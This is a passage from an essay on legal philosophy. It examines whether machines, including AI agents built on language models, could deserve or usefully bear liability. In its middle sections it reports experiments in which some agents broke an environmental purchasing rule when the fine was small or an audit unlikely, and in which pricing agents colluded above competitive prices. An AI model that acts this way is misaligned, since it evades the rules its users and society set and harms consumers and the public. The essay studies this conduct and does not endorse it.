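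Knowles finds List's rule poorly supported and proposes to hold the external circumstances fixed while leaving out some of the agent's psychology, such as desires and values. It is a good excuse that anyone would have done the same in those circumstances, but not that anyone exactly like me would have. In Claude's case, the quarrelling children are held fixed and Claude's own level of care is left out. On this rule Claude could have avoided the accident, because a more careful parent would have kept watching the road. Courts apply a similar test when they compare a driver with a reasonable person.

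Hage could object that Knowles takes this rule from the way people already make excuses, which would be the compatibilist fallacy again. But Hage also needs a source for his assumption that people do not deserve liability for what they could not avoid given all the facts. Everyday excuses do not support it, because they never take all the facts into account. Knowles also argues that holding all the facts fixed does not show what was "really" possible, since it is one choice of constraints among others. Hage has shown that desert lacks a foundation outside people's moral convictions, but he has not shown that the case against desert has such a foundation.

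### Whether being engineered makes a difference

Hage spends little time on whether machines deserve liability. Their behaviour is also determined or arbitrary, so he thinks the argument about humans applies even more strongly to them. But if compatibilists are right about humans, it remains open whether machines could deserve liability too.

List counts a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does, and if this description explains its behaviour better than a purely mechanical one. A thermostat and a chess computer fail because simpler explanations work for them, while more complex AI systems might pass. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied three such conditions to two agents built on language models and found that both agents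 met them all. On List's account, the agents would still not be responsible, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought.

Others think that machines could have every relevant capacity and still not be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history. They argue that being engineered deprives robots of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

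Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares designing a machine to covert manipulation. Suppose one man secretly limits a second man's options to different ways of harming a third person. The second man may still be responsible if he does what he genuinely wants. But he is not responsible if the first man manipulates his mind so that he cannot even conceive of doing anything else, although he acts on his own beliefs and desires. Courtenage thinks machines are like the manipulated man, because their designers determine what they seek. Companies have designers too, but they avoid this problem because they have human members. He allows that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

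Hage does not discuss this objection, but his other views suggest how he might answer it. People do not choose their genes or their upbringing, and parents and schools deliberately try to shape what children value. If getting one's values from others rules out desert, it seems to rule it out for people too. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has used manipulation cases to argue for that conclusion. Hage could add that people decide which causes count as improper, so engineering disqualifies an agent only if people choose to treat it as improper. Since he rejects desert anyway, an objection showing only that machines lack it would not trouble him.

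The comparison with upbringing is only partly convincing. Children usually grow up to question some of what their parents taught them, while the victim in Courtenage's example cannot. This suggests that what matters is whether an agent can revise its initial values. Most machines would fail that test, but a machine that could revise its goals would be in much the same position as a person.

### Two conditions for compatibilism

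In *Responsibility, Liability, and Retribution*, Hage and Waltermann set two conditions for compatibilists: the realist and the phenomenological view must be about the same thing, and it must be desirable to keep both. They consider the cognitive sciences relevant to each.

List's account could help with the first condition. If the driver who decides and the brain that sends signals to her leg are one system described at two levels, both views are about her. Without such a link, it would be unclear why a status that belongs to the person who decides should have consequences for the human being who goes to prison.

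The second condition is about whether the practice is worth having. Meeting it would not show that anybody deserves liability, because people might have good reason to keep talking about desert even if nobody deserved anything. Moore calls this kind of position fictionalism and considers it a less plausible way to save responsibility than compatibilism. Hage does not need the fiction, because he thinks good effects can justify liability without appealing to desert.

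## When holding a machine liable would serve a purpose

If nobody deserves liability, only its effects can justify it. Before discussing those effects, Hage gives a reason for treating some machines as agents. He borrows Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining or predicting what something does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For example, a lecturer who knows that students want to find out what the exam will cover, and expect to hear it in class, can predict that they will come. The same method works for a chimpanzee searching for hidden food, a chess program, and a self-driving car that takes a detour after receiving news of roadworks. Hage thinks attributing agency is worthwhile wherever it best explains or predicts behaviour, as it does for some machines.

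This is a reason to call a collision something the car did, but making the car liable requires a further reason. Chess players, for example, attribute plans to their computers, but fining a chess computer would benefit no one.

### Three purposes of liability

According to Hage, holding an agent liable can change that agent's future behaviour, change the behaviour of other agents, and satisfy people who want agents to bear the consequences of what they did. He assumes without argument that these results are desirable, although he mentions in a footnote that he is some kind of utilitarian and thinks all three promote happiness. Oddly, he leaves out compensating the victim, which is the most obvious reason to order a driver to pay. A utilitarian has good reason to include compensation, and it makes a large difference to the case for machine liability.

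Whether liability has these effects is an empirical question, and Hage calls his own answers speculative. He thinks all three are likely for humans. People who know they may be liable probably take this into account, and so do people who see others held liable. Many are also satisfied when a wrongdoer is held liable, because they believe (falsely, in Hage's view) that the wrongdoer deserves it.

Hage expects holding machines liable to achieve less than holding humans liable. Most people do not regard machines as real agents, so making a machine liable would satisfy few of them. Making a car liable would also teach human drivers little, because they do not identify with cars, though some might conclude that if even cars are liable, they certainly will be. Other machines might likewise learn that they can be held liable, but only if liability can influence machines at all.

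### Three kinds of machine

Whether holding a machine liable can serve a purpose depends on the machine. A simple program, such as one that takes routine administrative decisions, does not take liability into account, so making it liable would not change its behaviour.

A manufacturer can also design a program to be careful because it expects the program to be held liable. Hage compares this to changing the human genome to make people more obedient to rules. He thinks we probably should not want that for humans, but that it might be good in machines. He acknowledges that the effect then depends on how someone else, most likely a human, reacts to the machine's liability. The argument for holding the machine liable is therefore weak. A manufacturer has a reason to react only if the machine's liability costs it money, perhaps through lost sales, and a court could impose that cost more directly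 by making the manufacturer pay.

Liability would most clearly serve a purpose for a system that knows it may be liable and uses this knowledge in deciding what to do. Hage thinks such a system would need a broad aim, such as making a profit or contributing to the well-being of society, because a system that handles only one narrow task would have no reason to weigh liability against anything. It would not need a body, since a self-driving car differs from a trading program only in the devices attached to it. In 2017 Hage knew of no working system of this kind, though he thought people could probably already build one.

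### How AI agents respond to penalties

Agents built on language models now do some of what Hage described. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. The instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. In its strictest wording, the regulation required suppliers to have a certain environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the penalty, and ran each version 25 times.

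When the rule was worded as a command and the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 per cent. The researchers compare the drop to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The size and likelihood of a penalty affected whether at least some of the models complied.

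The experiment is also relevant to Hage's guess that machines might learn from what happens to others. With a softer wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time. Adding to the instructions that another company had been fined raised this to 92 per cent. The addition made little difference to GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model.

This supports Hage's claim that a machine can take liability into account. But in the experiment the company would pay the fine, not the purchasing agent. An agent that tries to save its user money already has a reason to avoid the user's liability, so lawmakers could get the same effect by making only the user liable.

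Other experiments impose the penalty instead of only announcing it. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Such agents often end up charging above the competitive price, even without communicating. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), agents with a prompt that stressed profitability averaged 0.57. Warning them that the market was monitored lowered the average to 0.24, while deducting from their profits for persistent overcharging lowered it to 0.08. The agents did not know how the deductions worked, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. They may simply have learned which prices were profitable. Garra ran each condition only seven times and used only one model.

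The evidence on fines is mixed, however. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) measures excess profit on a similar scale. Fines from a "warden" agent reduced excess profit only from 0.44 to 0.39, while a notice that behaviour would be monitored reduced it to 0.28.

Simply telling agents not to collude has equally uneven effects. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), this pushed prices almost down to the cost of supplying one more unit. In *Collusion Risks*, a similar instruction left prices near the monopoly level, though profits fell. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when it was enforced.

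None of these experiments shows a lasting effect of being held liable. Okamoto's agents responded to a few sentences in their instructions. Garra's agents did experience losses, but the lessons were stored only in a record of recent rounds and the agents' own notes, and the underlying model did not change. A new copy of the model, started without that record and those notes, would not be affected by those losses. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a memory of earlier fines, kept across sessions, might make compliance more durable, but they leave this to future research. Developers could also retrain the model after a court ruling, but then the effect would again depend on how the developers react.

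A human driver who pays damages is the same person who drives afterwards. With a language model, it is unclear what a court would be holding liable. The candidates include the model, one running copy of it, and that copy together with its stored memory. To change future behaviour, the court would have to choose something that both retains the lesson and makes the later decisions.

### Whether the public would be satisfied

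Hage's expectation that few people would care about holding machines liable is only partly right. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 people in the United States. Each read about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or fully autonomously. On a four-point scale starting at zero, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Many participants wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for humans).

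The same participants doubted that punishment would work. On a scale from –2 to 2, they rated its ability to satisfy retribution at –0.89 and to deter the machine at –0.75, although they thought machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55). People can want a punishment that would not satisfy them, and the survey did not measure how anyone felt after a machine was punished. Participants also held manufacturers, supervisors and others responsible, so punishing one of those might satisfy them just as well, a question Lima and colleagues leave open.

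Hage reports a remark by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that some people think machines that earn money, for instance by trading shares, deserve to be taxed. Taxing the machines would then please those people, whether or not it affected the machines' behaviour.

### Whether the law would work in practice

Marek Jakubiec and Hage's co-editor Brożek argue that legislators could make machines liable but would be unwise to do so. They think such rules would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action", because people understand liability in terms of beliefs, intentions and free will, and do not see machines that way. To make this plausible, they imagine a likeable and helpful man, Mr Y, who turns out to be an android. They expect most people would then stop feeling grateful to him or sorry for him, and would blame him no more than they would blame a falling stone.

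Waltermann replies that nobody has shown that such rules would fail. She suspects they could work, because people easily adopt the intentional stance and law itself influences how people see the world. The survey by Lima and colleagues gives her some support, since many participants wanted to punish machines they considered almost unaware. But people are less willing to give machines a place in the legal system. Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, mention a survey in which only about a third of American participants would grant legal personhood and standing even to an AI that could feel.

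Brożek and Jakubiec's objection, like the objection that machines are not conscious, has less force against damages than against punishment. An injured pedestrian can use damages to pay her hospital bills, whatever she thinks of the car.

### Who would pay

But a car that owns nothing cannot pay her. This worries Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant, more than any question about what machines are. They agree with Hage that the law can treat almost anything as a person, and that the consequences determine whether it should. But they expect the consequences to be bad, because companies could let machines do the risky work and then blame the machine when something went wrong.

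They give the example of the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts would not make the member states pay them. Courts rarely hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, and an autonomous machine may have nobody controlling it. Its makers could give it an initial fund, but once the money was gone, victims would have no one to claim from.

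Bryson (2018) argues in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* that penalties would not deter a machine. Humans dread isolation and the loss of power, so prison and fines matter to them. Bryson imagines a robot with a bomb that explodes if the robot is alone for five minutes. The explosion would harm the robot far more than ten minutes of loneliness harms a human, but the threat would not necessarily motivate it to seek company. The example shows that the prospect of harm does not motivate a system unless something in the system responds to it, but not that the response must involve dread. Some of Okamoto's agents adjusted their choices to the size of a fine, and Hage's argument requires only that kind of response.

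Waltermann answers the worry about shields by pointing out that more than one party can be liable. If a driver injures a pedestrian and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, both can be liable. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model, a victim to whom several parties are liable for the same damage can claim the full amount from any of them, but cannot collect it twice. Lawmakers could hold the car and its manufacturer liable in the same way. Waltermann's claim is that machine liability need not let humans escape liability, not that lawmakers should adopt it.

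This meets the objection as long as the manufacturer's liability remains as strong as it would be if the car were not liable. But then the victim will claim from the manufacturer, and it is hard to see what the car's liability adds. A machine's liability could help where no human is liable. Waltermann mentions that under German law, someone who uses a software agent may escape liability for a breach of contract the agent caused if he did not violate any duty himself. A machine with its own money or insurance could fill that gap, but so could a rule that makes the user liable without fault, which would not require deciding what a machine may own. Participants in the survey by Lima and colleagues opposed letting machines hold assets (–0.96 on a scale from –2 to 2).

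Even if a machine had assets, humans would usually bear the loss. In some countries, maritime law lets claimants sue a ship itself and have it sold to pay them, but the shipowner bears the loss. A machine's fund or insurance would similarly have to come from its makers, owners or users. The best case for machine liability may therefore be a trading program that earns and keeps its own money, has the goal of increasing it, and keeps a record of what earlier mistakes cost. Damages would then work against the program's goal and compensate the victim, at least until the money ran out.

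### The law at the end of 2026

Lawmakers have so far kept liability with humans and companies. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" who would have to compensate for any damage they cause. According to Bryson, the Commission soon dismissed the idea. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, instead makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. National rules on negligence can make users liable as well. In the United States, courts look for a person or company that could have foreseen the harm or that sold a defective product, and Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI by law. Hage can accept all of this, since he allowed from the start that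 holding programmers or users liable might work better. A permanent ban would be harder to reconcile with his view that the answer may change as machines change.
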